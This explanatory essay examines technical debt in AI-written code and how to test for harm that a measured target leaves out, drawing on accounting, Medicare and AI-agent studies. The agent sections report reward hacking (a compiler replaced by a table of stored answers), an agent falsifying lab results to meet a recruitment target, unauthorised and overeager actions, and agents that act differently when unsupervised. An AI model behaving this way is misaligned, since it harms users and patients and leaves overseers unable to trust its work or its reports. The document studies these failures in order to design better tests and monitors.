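| | Pairs | Starting from developers' code | Starting from the agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All later tasks | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Agent's own code already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Agent's own code passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

Overall, agents did 14 percentage points worse on their own code than on the developers' code. All of that gap came from cases where their code had already failed the earlier tests. Where it had passed them, agents did slightly better on their own code, but the difference was not statistically significant. When agents succeeded from both starting points, they used almost the same amount of computation.

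For agents, the problem seems to be mostly unrepaired faults rather than code that works but is hard to change. An agent that inherited a fault also solved the new task itself 7.6 percentage points less often. In one project, an agent lost the line endings when it split a text into lines. On the next task it found its own faulty code, copied the method and failed again.

The 14-point gap probably overstates the harm to a real team. The agents could not see the tests they were failing, while most teams run their existing tests before merging a change. In 28% of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had not produced a valid change at the previous step, so the next attempt started with a feature missing, which a team would notice. Some tests may also have been unfair. The AI company OpenAI has pointed out that tests taken from pull requests can be too strict, because developers wrote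 them to check one particular solution. About a quarter of the inherited failures that Pan and colleagues found involved missing or mismatched names, which might reflect this problem.

The agent's code was not always safe to build on, even when it passed the tests. When one project moved to a new version of Python, its developers defined a few replacement names for the whole file, while the agent corrected only the lines that the task affected. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. Later code relied on the replacement names, and 8 of 10 tests then failed on the agent's version. This is technical debt in the strict sense, though a developer who had worked with the agent's version from the start would probably not have used names that didn't exist.

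The study's main limitation is that its sequences are short, with only two later tasks each. The projects and changes are also small. The median project has about 1,700 lines of code, and the median human change touched 17 of them. The agents' disadvantage on the new task alone grew from 4.0 points at the second task to 7.2 at the third, so it might keep growing in a longer sequence. Both models are recent, but stronger ones are available. These might leave fewer faults behind, which should reduce the agents' disadvantage if inherited faults are its main cause.

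### Why the findings differ

| | Later changes to the code | Who made them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor study | Months of ordinary work | Projects' own developers, often with AI | More complexity, and a brief gain in speed |
| Borg and colleagues | One | New developers without AI | No detectable penalty |
| METR, 2026 | None | Nobody | Maintainers would reject about half |
| Orlanski and colleagues | Two to seven | The same AI model | Erosion and verbosity usually rose |
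| Pan and colleagues | Two | The same AI system | A penalty only where earlier tests failed |

The choice of measure probably explains most of the disagreement. Studies that examine the code itself, or ask maintainers about it, find that AI-written code is worse. The two studies that had someone make the next change to both AI-written and human-written code found that the AI-written code was no harder to change, provided it worked. Pan and colleagues also checked six properties of the agents' earlier changes, including complexity and size, and none predicted when the agent's code would hinder the next task. That evidence is weak because there were only 36 such cases.

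Complexity may still matter in the long run. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research, mostly on human-written software, that links higher technical debt to more bugs and slower delivery of new features. The 2.4% rise in rework in their own Copilot study meant more work for reviewers and authors at the time, but it may reduce the debt that remains.

Averages can also hide how much code there is to maintain, since each file may be easy to read even when there are many of them. In the experiment by Borg and colleagues, the two solutions that added the most code had the two highest average scores for code health. The longer one added over 10,000 lines, and much of it consisted of comments, tests and a large library.

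Small mistakes have more time to add up in longer tasks. In the tax example, someone who only has to add a new payment method may never notice the forty copies of the rate. A two-hour task is therefore a weak test of decisions that matter mainly when a program needs restructuring.

Skill and supervision also matter. Borg and colleagues' participants were mostly experienced professionals, who could reject bad suggestions. The median project in the Cursor study had three contributors, so there may have been nobody else to review a change. No person intervened in the benchmarks.

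Borg and colleagues gave every solution to a developer who had not written it, but in an ordinary team the author often makes the next change too. A developer who wrote the code by hand will remember why it works as it does, while one who accepted it from an AI may not. The experiment could not detect any such loss, because nobody in the second stage worked on their own code.

### If AI also makes maintenance cheaper

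Even if AI-written code contains more technical debt, the debt may be cheap to carry if AI also does the maintenance. An AI agent can edit forty copies of a tax rate in seconds. Let s be the hours saved by writing code quickly, n the number of later changes, e the extra hours that the debt adds to each change when people do the work, and k the fraction of those extra hours that remains when AI helps. Ignoring interest, the debt causes a net loss if

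n × k × e > s.

Suppose that quick work saves 10 hours but adds one hour to each of 20 later changes. Without AI, the extra maintenance takes 20 hours, for a net loss of 10. If AI removes 70% of the extra work, the maintenance takes only 6 hours, for a net saving of 4. But if AI also makes changes so easy that the company makes 60 of them, the extra maintenance takes 18 hours. That is a net loss of 8 hours, so reducing the extra work per change does not guarantee that quick work saves time overall.

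Companies may also have reason to delay cleaning up code. Unlike a neglected building, which usually costs more to repair each year, code may take less work to clean up as AI improves. The growth rate g in the backlog equation would then be negative. If a cleanup would take 100 hours now and 40 next year, a company might sensibly put it off, provided that the code does little harm in the meantime.

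The direct evidence gives this reply some support. In Pan and colleagues' study, agents used almost no extra computing when they built on their own working code. In *SlopCodeBench*, GPT-5.5 cost an average of $1.51 a step, so even twice that would be trivial compared with an engineer's wages. However, these figures exclude the time people would spend dealing with the agents' failures. GPT-5.5 fully solved only about one step in seven, and a person might have had to finish many of the rest. If debt makes failure more likely, it will cost more in engineers' wages than in computing.

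AI may also help less where maintenance is hardest. At the company that doubled its pull requests, He and colleagues found that the gain was much smaller in old code. This is only suggestive, because old code differs from new code in many ways besides its technical debt.

To settle the question, researchers would need to follow comparable parts of the same software for several years, with chance deciding which parts developers write with AI. They would also need to vary who does the later work:

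| | People maintain it without AI | People maintain it with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Code written without AI | Cost per change | Cost per change |
| Code written with AI | Cost per change | Cost per change |

The cost would have to include the AI bill, failed attempts, any harm to users, and the time engineers spend writing, reviewing and repairing code. Borg and colleagues compared the two cells in the left-hand column for a single change. Pan and colleagues' study is closest to the right-hand column, but its agents worked without people and made only two later changes.

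If the reply is right, the gap between the two rows should be small in the right-hand column and stay small as the code ages. Researchers would also have to add up the cost of all the changes, because even if each change costs little, the total could be higher if AI leaves a company with three times as much code to maintain.

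## How to test for harm outside the boundary

A fair comparison of maintenance costs depends on recording something that played no part in judging the original code. The same is true of any test for silent harm, whether the policy belongs to a department, a company or an AI agent. Suppose a head office with many departments like A wants to know whether a bonus for low spending leads managers to neglect their machines. It could proceed as follows:

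1. Name the outside variable before the test starts, and decide how large a worsening would matter. Here the variable might be repair costs over three years, and the smallest rise worth acting on might be 5%.
2. Have someone outside the departments record it, such as an inspector who gets no bonus.
3. Keep the inspector's findings out of the bonus, and preferably away from the managers until the test ends.
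4. Vary the optimisation pressure by offering randomly chosen departments no bonus, a small one or a large one.
5. Compare the results with a baseline policy. The departments with no bonus provide one, since some of their machines will break down too.
6. Keep recording after the bonus year has closed, because neglected machines may take years to fail.
7. Add up the savings and the repair costs for the whole company.

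Naming the variable first makes head office less likely to mistake a chance change for an effect of the bonus. If it checked 20 independent variables that the bonus did not affect, each at the usual 5% significance level, there would be a 64% chance that at least one appeared to have changed. Head office should also keep repairs out of the bonus, because counting them would give managers a reason to look after the machines, and head office would then be testing a different bonus.

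The hypothesis is that the bonus lowers spending and raises later repair costs, with nothing in the year's figures to show it. Several results would count against all or part of this:

| Result | What it counts against |
|---|---|
| Repair costs stay within 5% of the baseline | Harm large enough to matter |
| Repair costs rise just as much in departments with no bonus | The bonus as the cause |
| Neglected machines break down within the year and push up A's own spending | The harm being silent |
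| Repair costs rise by less than departments save | A net loss |

The first row counts as evidence only if the test was large enough to detect a 5% rise. If a large bonus did no more harm than a small one, that would be evidence against optimisation pressure as the cause, unless managers with the small bonus had already stopped all servicing.

### Simulated worlds with a withheld score

Researchers can run this kind of test with few resources in a simulated world, where they can see everything that happens. In the box puzzle from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, the agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one for every step. The short route, which leaves the box stuck, therefore earns slightly more than the longer route that keeps it movable. The researchers trained two learning programs for a million steps each. Both learned to earn a high reward but ignored whether the box could be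 moved back, so they did poorly on the score that the researchers had withheld from them.

Each of these puzzles contains one side effect chosen by its designers. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a more varied test from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for creating patterns in some places and removing them in others. It can also disturb green patterns that have no effect on its reward. A program generates the levels at random, and *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) points out that each level offers many possible side effects, which unfold over time. Agents trained only for reward did their tasks well but tended to cause a lot of damage.

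Wainwright and Eckersley used the damage score only for testing. If they had penalised agents for disturbing green cells during training, the agents might have learned to avoid green cells without learning to avoid damage in general.

To measure the damage, they compared the board with boards on which the agent had done nothing, rather than with its starting state, because some changes would have happened without the agent. This works in a game, but inaction is sometimes the most harmful choice. In Wainwright and Eckersley's example, an agent driving a car might conclude that taking its hands off the wheel is the least disruptive option. For a company, the natural baseline is usually the policy it would otherwise have used.

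### Recent tests of AI agents

Tests of language-model agents apply the same idea to office work and programming. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorised, and a program compared this list with every change the agent made. A request to cancel one meeting, for example, does not authorise the agent to cancel the whole series.

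The agents met the goal in 89% of runs, and in 12.8% of those runs they also made an unauthorised change. The 12.8% figure is misleadingly high because it includes ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question before acting. For these requests, the program counted the goal as met whatever the agent did. Without them, the figure is 4.1%.

Models differed widely in how often they made unauthorised changes. DeepSeek V3.2 made them in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%, although the two met the goal about equally often (87.6% and 88.1% of runs). A buyer comparing only success rates would have had little reason to prefer either. These rates do not measure the damage that today's agents cause, because both models are now well behind the newest and an unauthorised change may do no harm.

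Researchers can spoil a test like this by telling the agent where the boundary is. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary jobs such as tidying a folder, where an overeager agent might delete the only copy of important passwords. The coding agent Claude Code never overstepped when the instructions spelled out what it was allowed to do, but it overstepped in 17.1% of runs when the researchers removed only that passage.

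Qu and colleagues also checked that each scenario could reveal a problem. They ran each one with scripted agents ranging from cautious to reckless, and kept it only if the reckless agent fell into more traps than the cautious one. They recorded the agents' internal file edits as well as their typed commands, because any harmful edit missing from the records would have counted as safe behaviour.

Neither of these studies tested whether pressure to raise a score causes the harm. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) came closer. It has 40 scenarios, each with two sets of instructions. One mentions a performance target, and the other tells the agent to reach it. In one scenario, an agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients in the database qualify.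 When told to reach the target, Minimax-M2.7 rewrote the laboratory results of the other 25.

The table gives the share of runs in which a panel of AI judges found a deliberate violation, for five of the 12 models.

| | Instructions mention the target | Instructions tell the agent to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 17.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 27.5% | 45.0% |
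| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.0% | 42.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 56.4% | 69.2% |

Eight of the 12 models committed more violations under the direct order, and three committed fewer. The average rose only from 29% to 33%, which is weak evidence that firmer instructions do more harm. Both versions contain a target, so the comparison doesn't show how these models behave without one. Many of the violations were falsified measurements, like the rewritten laboratory results, which an audit could correct.

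*EAIR* (2026) varied the pressure more directly, in a simulation where several AI agents dealt with customers. Each agent could approve small compensation payments, but their combined payments had to stay under a cap of $40 a quarter. Under mild pressure to meet performance targets, payments that were each within the rules added up to more than the cap in 21 of 30 runs. Under strong pressure, this happened in 26 of 30. With so few runs, the difference could easily be due to chance. The success rate on the service target was 7.3% at both pressure levels, so if the stronger pressure did cause more overspending, it did so without improving that rate.

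*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer example of a score rising while the thing it stands for gets worse. The researchers asked coding agents to build 30 programs, from a small file reader to an operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features, but the researchers hid tests that combined those features as a real user would. For example, an agent working on a database could see separate tests for joining two tables and for grouping the results, while a hidden test did both in one query.

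A search program repeatedly asked the agent for improvements and selected whichever version scored best on the visible tests. In one run, the agent had to build a compiler, which translates source code into instructions that a computer can execute:

| | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version, a genuine compiler | 53% | 43% |
| Version that the search selected | 97% | 0% |

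The selected version was a 2,900-line table that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored answers. Such deliberate cheating was rare. More often, agents built features that worked on their own but failed when combined. Across all the tasks, more rounds of search did not reliably close the gap between scores on the visible and hidden tests, and in several settings they widened it.

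Zhao and colleagues treat any gap between visible and hidden test scores as a sign of reward hacking, which seems too strict. Combining features may be harder than building them one at a time, so an honest programmer could also do worse on the hidden tests. The compiler result is more convincing because the hidden score fell as the visible one rose. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) found a milder version of this when longer tasks and unreliable tools put agents under pressure. Agents planning trips could still produce itineraries that looked feasible, but those itineraries broke more of the user's explicit requirements.

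Comparison with a baseline can also show that an apparent harm is not real. On SWE-bench Verified, the problem set from METR's larger study, AI agents typically change 2.33 times as many lines as human developers do, which looks like extra work for reviewers. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) found that 61% of the agents' extra edits were to tests, which a reviewer may welcome. They then undid each block of code in turn and counted it as necessary if the program no longer passed its tests. On average, 88.7% of an agent's code was necessary, compared with 86.4% of a developer's.

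When the researchers added further checks of what the code did, agents went from 2.3 percentage points better than developers to 4.5 points worse. Which group appears to do better therefore depends on the checks used, and the added ones probably favour developers because they use the developers' own solution as a reference. Neither result supports the impression that a patch 2.33 times as long contains much useless code.

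### Tests on real users and staff

A simulation contains only the side effects that its designers made possible. Tests on real people can include others, provided that somebody records them.

Companies often test a product change by giving it to a random group of users while the rest keep the old version. Suppose a team hopes that more notifications will make people open its app more often. The team might also track a *guardrail metric*, a number it is not trying to improve but has agreed not to damage, such as the share of users who cancel each month. It might decide in advance to drop the change if that share rises by more than 0.1 percentage points compared with users who keep the old version.

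Guardrails often need far larger tests than teams expect. If 2% of users normally cancel each month, the team needs about 308,000 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.1 percentage points. With 20,000 in each group, it would miss a real rise of that size about nine times in ten, and might then report that cancellations had not risen. A safer rule is to launch only if the whole confidence interval for the rise lies below 0.1 points, so that a test that is too small delays the launch.

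Some users may tolerate the notifications for two months and then leave. To detect this, a company can keep a *holdout group*, a random set of users who stay on the old version long after everyone else has switched. Holdouts also reveal small harms that add up. If a company makes 40 changes in a year and each raises monthly cancellations by 0.02 percentage points, no ordinary test would detect the harm from any one change, but together they would raise cancellations from 2% to 2.8%. A holdout group of about 6,000 users who received none of the changes would probably be enough to detect the total. The company has to count everyone it originally assigned to each group, including people who have left, or its most annoyed users will drop out of the comparison.

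The person recording the harm should not gain from finding it or from finding none. A department that reports its own side effects has a reason to find few. NHS trusts' estimates of their own repairs and manufacturers' reports of their own pollution have this weakness, but satellite readings of air quality do not. People who bear the harm are not neutral either. Reviewers who time themselves might overstate their hours if they hope to get more colleagues.

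Researchers often cannot run a randomised experiment. A government, for example, will not choose hospitals at random to neglect. Researchers then have to look for a natural comparison, as they did with companies that only just met their earnings forecasts.

### A worked design: reviewer minutes

Code review is easier to randomise. At the company that doubled its pull requests, He and colleagues found that AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. We can't tell from this how much work the changes gave reviewers, because much of that time may have been spent waiting and developers chose when to use AI.

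Suppose a company trains a coding agent by rewarding it for every change that reviewers merge. The company wants to know whether this training makes the agent's changes take more work to review. Its baseline is the agent before this training. It could also test a version saved halfway through to see whether review time grows with the amount of training.

The company randomly assigns each task to one version of the agent, and reviewers do not know which version wrote the change. Software records the minutes they actively spend reviewing each change. A team that is not evaluated on merged changes manages these records, and the minutes never enter the agent's reward. All the minutes reviewers spend on a task count, even if the agent splits it into several pull requests or the reviewers reject the result. Otherwise the agent could appear to save review time by splitting up its work, and the time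 spent on rejected work would be left out.

The number of changes needed for each version is

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ² / δ².

Here δ is the smallest rise in review time that the company wants to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of review time across changes. For a 5% significance level, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of δ, z₂ is 0.84. To detect a rise of 2 minutes when the standard deviation is 10 minutes, the company needs 2 × 7.85 × 100 / 4, or about 392 changes per version.

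| Rise to detect | Standard deviation | What the company assigns at random | Changes per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 10 minutes | Tasks | 392 |
| 1 minute | 10 minutes | Tasks | 1,570 |
| 2 minutes | 20 minutes | Tasks | 1,570 |
| 2 minutes | 10 minutes | Reviewers, with 20 changes each | 1,137 |

The third row may be the most realistic, because a few changes take hours to review and these increase the standard deviation.

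The last row addresses strain that affects reviews of both versions. If the trained agent's changes slow everybody down, people who review both versions may hurry through all their work. Review times then fall for both versions, and the comparison doesn't show the strain. The company can avoid this by assigning each reviewer, or preferably each team, to only one version. But reviews by the same person tend to resemble each other, so each one adds less information. The company has to multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of reviews per person and ρ is the correlation between them. With 20 reviews each and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9. Assigning whole teams would usually require an even larger sample.

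Average review time can hide harm if reviewers skim. Suppose a careful review takes an average of 20 minutes for the old version's changes and 22 for the new version's, and the longer reviews tempt reviewers to skim 12% of the new version's changes, at 5 minutes each. The new version's average is then 0.88 × 22 + 0.12 × 5, or almost exactly 20 minutes. The company would find no difference, although careful reviews now take longer and 12% of changes get hardly any review.

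The company can test its reviewers by planting bugs. An engineer adds small, known bugs to a random sample of changes, counts how many the reviewers catch, and removes the rest before anyone merges the code. Goel and colleagues used this method on automated tests instead of human reviewers. They planted 1,962 bugs, and tests written by AI agents caught 68% of them.

If careful reviewers catch 70% of planted faults and skimming reviewers catch 10%, the overall rate for the new version will be about 63%. Detecting the difference between 70% and 63% takes about 670 planted faults per version, which is more than the number of changes in the basic test. An increase in very short reviews is easier to detect. If almost no reviews of the old version take less than six minutes but 12% of reviews of the new version do, 100 changes per version should be enough to show the difference. Reviews might also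 be short because the new version's code is easier to check, but then reviewers would still catch the planted faults. A few very short reviews are therefore a good reason to start planting faults.

The engineer has to place the faults the same way for both versions. In the study by Goel and colleagues, the agents' tests caught 73% of the bugs in code the task needed but only 31% of the bugs in code it did not need. A difference in placement could therefore be mistaken for a difference in care. Reviewers who know about the planted faults may also read everything more closely than usual, which would make skimming look rarer than it is.

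**Adding up both sides.** The company should keep recording for perhaps six months after the last merge, to include the time developers spend repairing each version's code. Suppose each version gets 400 tasks. Reviewers merge 240 of the old version's changes and 280 of the new version's, but spend 2 minutes longer on each of the new version's tasks.

| | If a merged change saves 30 minutes | If it saves 15 minutes |
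|---|---|---|
| 40 extra merged changes | +1,200 minutes | +600 minutes |
| Extra review of 400 tasks | −800 minutes | −800 minutes |
| Total before repairs | +400 minutes | −200 minutes |

Reviewers are equally worse off in both columns, but only the second shows a net loss. A test of this size can detect the harm to reviewers without showing whether the company gains or loses time overall. The 95% confidence interval around a measured rise of 2 minutes runs from about 0.6 to 3.4, so the extra review could have taken anywhere from 240 to 1,360 minutes. In the first column, the company's net result might therefore be anywhere from 960 minutes saved to 160 minutes lost. The number of extra merged changes is also uncertain, which widens the range.

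### What a test can miss

A test covers only the variables someone thought to record. The reviewer test would miss the loss of mentoring that many developers reported in Newman and colleagues' survey, because that loss does not show up in minutes or planted faults. Wang and Huang's distortion index is the same for every omitted quality, so it cannot identify which one to check first. Asking the people who might be affected is probably a better way to choose, although they may not know what to look for either.

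Different situations can produce identical records, as in the example of corrosion that never affects a machine's output. An average review time of 20 minutes could come from careful review of simple code or from a mixture of long reviews and skimming. A flat rate of reverts is just as ambiguous. A larger sample of the same records would give the company a more precise estimate of each number but would not show which situation produced it.

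A guardrail can become a target too. If the company started rewarding the agent for low reviewer minutes, the agent might learn to write reassuring summaries that discourage close reading. Zhao and colleagues tested a mild form of publishing a guardrail by adding tests of combined features to the tests that agents could see. The gap between visible and hidden scores fell from 35 to 9 percentage points for a database, but it grew by 25 points for a compiler. They could measure these changes only because they had not shown agents the original hidden tests. An organisation that publishes one guardrail therefore needs another measure that it keeps hidden.

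Some policies behave well only under observation. In another puzzle from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, the agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut if a supervisor is present and nothing otherwise. Both programs learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent, so a test with the supervisor always present would not have revealed the problem. Wang and Huang suggest comparing an AI system's behaviour with and without evaluation to estimate λ, the extent to which evaluation drives that behaviour. This requires observing the system without its being able to tell, which may be difficult with a capable model.

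Finally, a test may miss harm because it is too small. Claude Opus 4.7 committed no violations in the 40 scenarios that Li, Fung and colleagues wrote. A model that fails in a share p of such scenarios has a (1 − p)⁴⁰ chance of getting through all 40 without a failure, which is still 2.5% when p is 8.8%. The model could therefore fail in about one scenario in eleven and still have a perfect record. The reviewer test has the same weakness. If the true rise in review time were 1 minute instead of 2, a test with 392 changes per version would miss it about seven times in ten. At a company that reviews 100,000 changes a year, that extra minute would add up to nearly 1,700 hours.

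## What reduces the harm, and what only moves it

Head office can fix the ledger for departments A and B by charging B's repair to A. A's line then becomes −60 if the repair costs 160 and +30 if it costs 70, so A's manager gains from skipping the service only when the company does too. Charging harm to whoever caused it is harder outside a ledger, because people respond to the new boundary of what is measured just as they did to the old one. Researchers have studied two large reforms of this kind, one in accounting and one in American hospitals.

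### Putting leases on the balance sheet

An airline that borrows money to buy an aircraft has to report a debt. Until 2019, an airline that leased the same aircraft for ten years could often classify the contract as an "operating lease". Under that classification, it recorded each year's rent as a cost and mentioned the remaining payments only in the notes to its accounts. In 2016, companies reported more than 85% of their leases this way.

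Two new standards changed this. Most countries outside the United States use IFRS 16, and the United States uses its counterpart, ASC 842. Under IFRS 16, a company records the present value of its future lease payments as both an asset and a liability, according to the IFRS Foundation. At 5% interest, ten annual payments of $1 million would add about $7.7 million to both its assets and its liabilities.

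*Review of academic literature* (2025) summarises research on both lease standards and was written by staff of the International Accounting Standards Board, which wrote IFRS 16. It reports that liabilities rose by an average of 31% at 74 European tourism companies. When the American companies with the largest lease commitments first put them on the balance sheet, their share prices fell, although the notes to their accounts had disclosed the commitments for years. Many investors had apparently not read the notes closely.

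Both standards still let companies keep leases of a year or less off the balance sheet, along with most payments that vary with something like a shop's sales. If a retailer replaces a fixed rent of $1 million with $500,000 plus a share of sales that it expects to come to another $500,000, its expected rent is unchanged, but its recorded liability falls by half, to $3.9 million.

American companies seem to have used this. Among those that leased heavily or had little other debt, short-term and variable payments rose from 9% of rental expense in 2018 to 24% in 2019. Some of that rise may reflect better reporting, since companies had to review their contracts to apply the new rules. But in another sample, companies whose borrowing costs were sensitive to their debts cut the minimum length of new leases by 22%. A shorter lease makes a company look less indebted but exposes it to a higher rent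 at renewal.

Other companies bought assets instead of leasing them. Listed airlines cut their operating leases by 7% to 10%, bought aircraft, and ended up with more idle capacity. But a study of 1,742 American companies found no damage to their value or employment and no increase in their risk. Several other studies found that companies discovered wasteful leases while preparing for the new rules and became more efficient. On balance, the reform gave investors better information, and the evasion seems to have done little economic harm.

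IFRS 16 made companies report leases as debt, but as a side effect it stopped rent from reducing EBITDA (profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation), which many managers' pay depends on. A company with revenue of $10 million, rent of $1 million and other running costs of $7 million used to report EBITDA of $2 million. IFRS 16 replaces the rent with depreciation and interest, which EBITDA leaves out, so the same company now reports $3 million. IASB's *Academic literature review* (2026) describes a comparison of German companies that use IFRS with others that use German national rules. The IFRS companies leased more after the change, especially where managers' pay depended on EBITDA or a similar measure. The extra leasing was not obviously wasteful, because these companies' investment efficiency improved on average.

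### Paying hospitals for the whole recovery

Since the 1980s, Medicare, the American public health insurance for elderly and disabled people, has paid hospitals a fixed sum per stay based on the diagnosis. A hospital that shortens a stay therefore keeps what it saves. Nursing homes and rehabilitation centres bill Medicare separately. Suppose a patient's last day in hospital costs the hospital $800, and discharging the patient a day early costs Medicare $1,000 in extra nursing-home care. The early discharge saves the hospital $800 but raises the total cost by $200.

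In April 2016 Medicare began setting hospitals a target price for hip and knee replacements that covered both the operation and care in the 90 days after discharge. Providers billed as before, but at the end of the year Medicare compared the total with the target. If the total was below the target, the hospital could earn a bonus, provided it met a quality standard. From the second year, a hospital whose total was above the target could owe a repayment.

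Medicare used a lottery to assign 75 metropolitan areas to bundled payment and 121 to a control group, so this is much stronger evidence than the lease studies. It dropped eight of the 75 before the programme started. Finkelstein, Ji and colleagues analysed the first year in *Mandatory Medicare Bundled Payment Program for Lower Extremity Joint Replacement* (2018). Hospitals in the control areas sent 33.7% of patients to nursing homes or other institutions, and hospitals with bundled payment sent 2.9 percentage points fewer. Spending per patient was $453 lower with bundled payment, just short of statistical significance. Neither measures of quality nor patients' health before surgery differed between the groups.

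Later evaluations by the Lewin Group, a consultancy working for Medicare, cover the areas where the programme stayed compulsory. These areas had the highest spending beforehand.

| Period | Payments per patient, relative to control hospitals | Medicare's result after bonuses and repayments |
|---|---|---|
| April 2016 to 2019 | $1,511 lower | $72 million saved (not significant) |
| 2020 to September 2021 | Lower, but by less | $95 million lost |
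| October 2021 to 2023 | $975 lower | $113 million saved |

Medicare did not always save money from lower payments, because it gave much of the saving back as bonuses. Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary Regulation*, estimated that in its first two years the programme reduced claims by only about $250 per patient across all the areas, and that bonuses left government spending effectively unchanged. After those two years Medicare made the programme voluntary in about half of the areas, and roughly three-quarters of the hospitals there left. Those that stayed tended to have costs already below the target, so they could collect bonuses without changing anything. Widening the boundary is much less useful if participants can opt out.

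The Lewin Group's *CMS Comprehensive Care for Joint Replacement Model* (2021) found no worsening in deaths, emergency visits or unplanned readmissions over the first four years. But Medicare's claims do not record unpaid care, and in the evaluators' survey, patients in the programme had needed more help from caregivers at home. Patients with hip fractures also did worse on three of eight measures of physical function, such as standing and using the toilet. About 3 to 6 more patients in every 100 declined on each of the three, and about 5 to 10 more in every 100 needed more help.

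This looks like a cost transfer from Medicare to families. Whether it was a net loss depends on how many extra hours relatives spent helping. If we value their time at $20 an hour, an average of about 75 extra hours per patient would cancel the $1,511 reduction. Since 5 to 10 more patients in 100 needed extra help, the average was probably well below that, though some families may have given far more.

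The problem may also have been temporary or a chance result. The Lewin Group's *CMS Comprehensive Care for Joint Replacement Model* (2023) reports that, in a later survey, fracture patients in both groups had similar recoveries and relied on caregivers to a similar degree, although those in the programme were less satisfied with how hospitals managed their care. The evaluators also found no sign that hospitals were postponing treatment until after day 90, which would have been the simplest way to move costs back outside the measured period.

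Patients having the most straightforward operations became healthier relative to the control group, so hospitals may have been avoiding people who would cost more. Before the programme, Black patients were 42% less likely than white patients to get a joint replacement, and the gap widened slightly to 45%.

The target prices also put pressure on hospitals that serve poor patients. CMS's *Comprehensive Care for Joint Replacement Model Evaluation* (2025), from the agency that runs Medicare, reports that of the 32 hospitals with the highest repayments per patient in 2023, 27 were these "safety-net" hospitals. They treated more fractures and more patients with insecure housing or nobody to help at home. A hospital has limited control over these factors, so counting their cost against it partly charges it for the patients it accepts. According to CMS's *Comprehensive Care for Joint Replacement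 (CJR) Model Generates Savings to Medicare* (2025), a successor programme scheduled for January 2026 covers five kinds of surgery and gives safety-net hospitals more protection.

### Charging whoever causes the cost

If nobody can merge two accounts, a charge can sometimes have the same effect. In the ledger, any charge above 100 for skipping the service makes A carry it out. Head office therefore only needs to know that the repair costs more than 100, not the exact figure of 160. If head office charged 160 when the repair cost only 70, A would spend 100 on the service to save B 70.

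A company could also charge teams for using its reviewers. Take the reviewer who can check 10 items a day and receives 9.5, so that each item takes two days on average. The average number of items waiting or under review is λ/(μ − λ), where λ is arrivals a day and μ is capacity. Differentiating this gives the total delay that one more item causes:

μ/(μ − λ)² = 10/0.25 = 40 days.

The person who submits the item waits two of those days, and the other 38 are spread across everyone else in the queue. At 8 arrivals a day, the delay to others is only two days, so a charge set for a quiet week would be 19 times too low in a busy one. The company can calculate the delay from arrivals and capacity alone, but the formula leaves out the quality of the reviews. None of the studies of review load described earlier tested such a charge, so its effect in practice is unknown.

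Under liability, people pay after the harm has happened. In the earlier example, skipping the service raises breakdowns from 10 to 30 in every 100 machines. If A has to pay for all of them, its bill rises by exactly the cost of the extra repairs it causes, and nobody has to work out which breakdowns those were. But liability deters A only if A expects to pay. In the ledger's 160 case, a manager who expects to escape payment half the time faces an average charge of 80 and will still skip a service that costs 100. A manager who has changed jobs before the machine fails pays nothing.

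The earlier finding on injury insurance suggests that such charges can work, since companies under earnings pressure had fewer recorded injuries where premiums were high.

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes a charge on data centres in Ohio. Electricity companies have to build power lines for the demand they expect, and if a data centre uses less than planned, other customers may have to pay for the unused capacity. Ohio now makes large data centres pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less. A centre that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 40 would pay for 85, which leaves 15 for others to cover instead of 60. Critics say the protection has flaws, and with contracts this long it is too early to know how much it will save households.

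As Faivre and Cen point out, the effect of a tax depends on what is taxed. A tax on electricity encourages companies to use less of it, while a tax on reserved capacity encourages them to predict their use better. Companies may also move to places without the tax, taking the harm with them. Some harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, may be poor candidates for a tax.

**Limits on submissions.** A limit is cruder than a charge, but it doesn't require anyone to put a price on reviewers' time. STOC's cap of five papers per author applies for the first time to its 2027 edition, and submissions still roughly doubled. They might have risen more without the cap, but it can restrain only the most prolific authors and doesn't limit the total if many more people start submitting. If the average paper has three authors, the 1,665 submissions contain about 5,000 author places, which 1,000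 people could fill without exceeding the cap.

Limits also exclude papers regardless of quality. Under a five-paper limit, an author with six strong papers has to hold one back, while another can submit five weak ones. STOC's rule that an author must explain each paper on video may be better targeted, because explaining a paper takes more effort for someone who doesn't understand it. It is also not yet known whether this rule has reduced the reviewers' load.

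### Weakening the incentive

An employer who cannot measure neglected work can still reward the measured work less. In the earlier example, a worker makes parts and looks after a machine. If the employer replaces the bonus of 3 with a flat wage, the employer loses parts worth 12, but the worker saves effort worth 6 and the machine gets two more units of care. The flat wage is therefore better if a unit of care is worth more than 3.

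A smaller bonus may be better than either. If v is the value of a unit of care, the best bonus is 3 − v/2 until that reaches zero:

| Value of a unit of care | Best bonus | Effort on parts | Effort on care |
|---|---|---|---|
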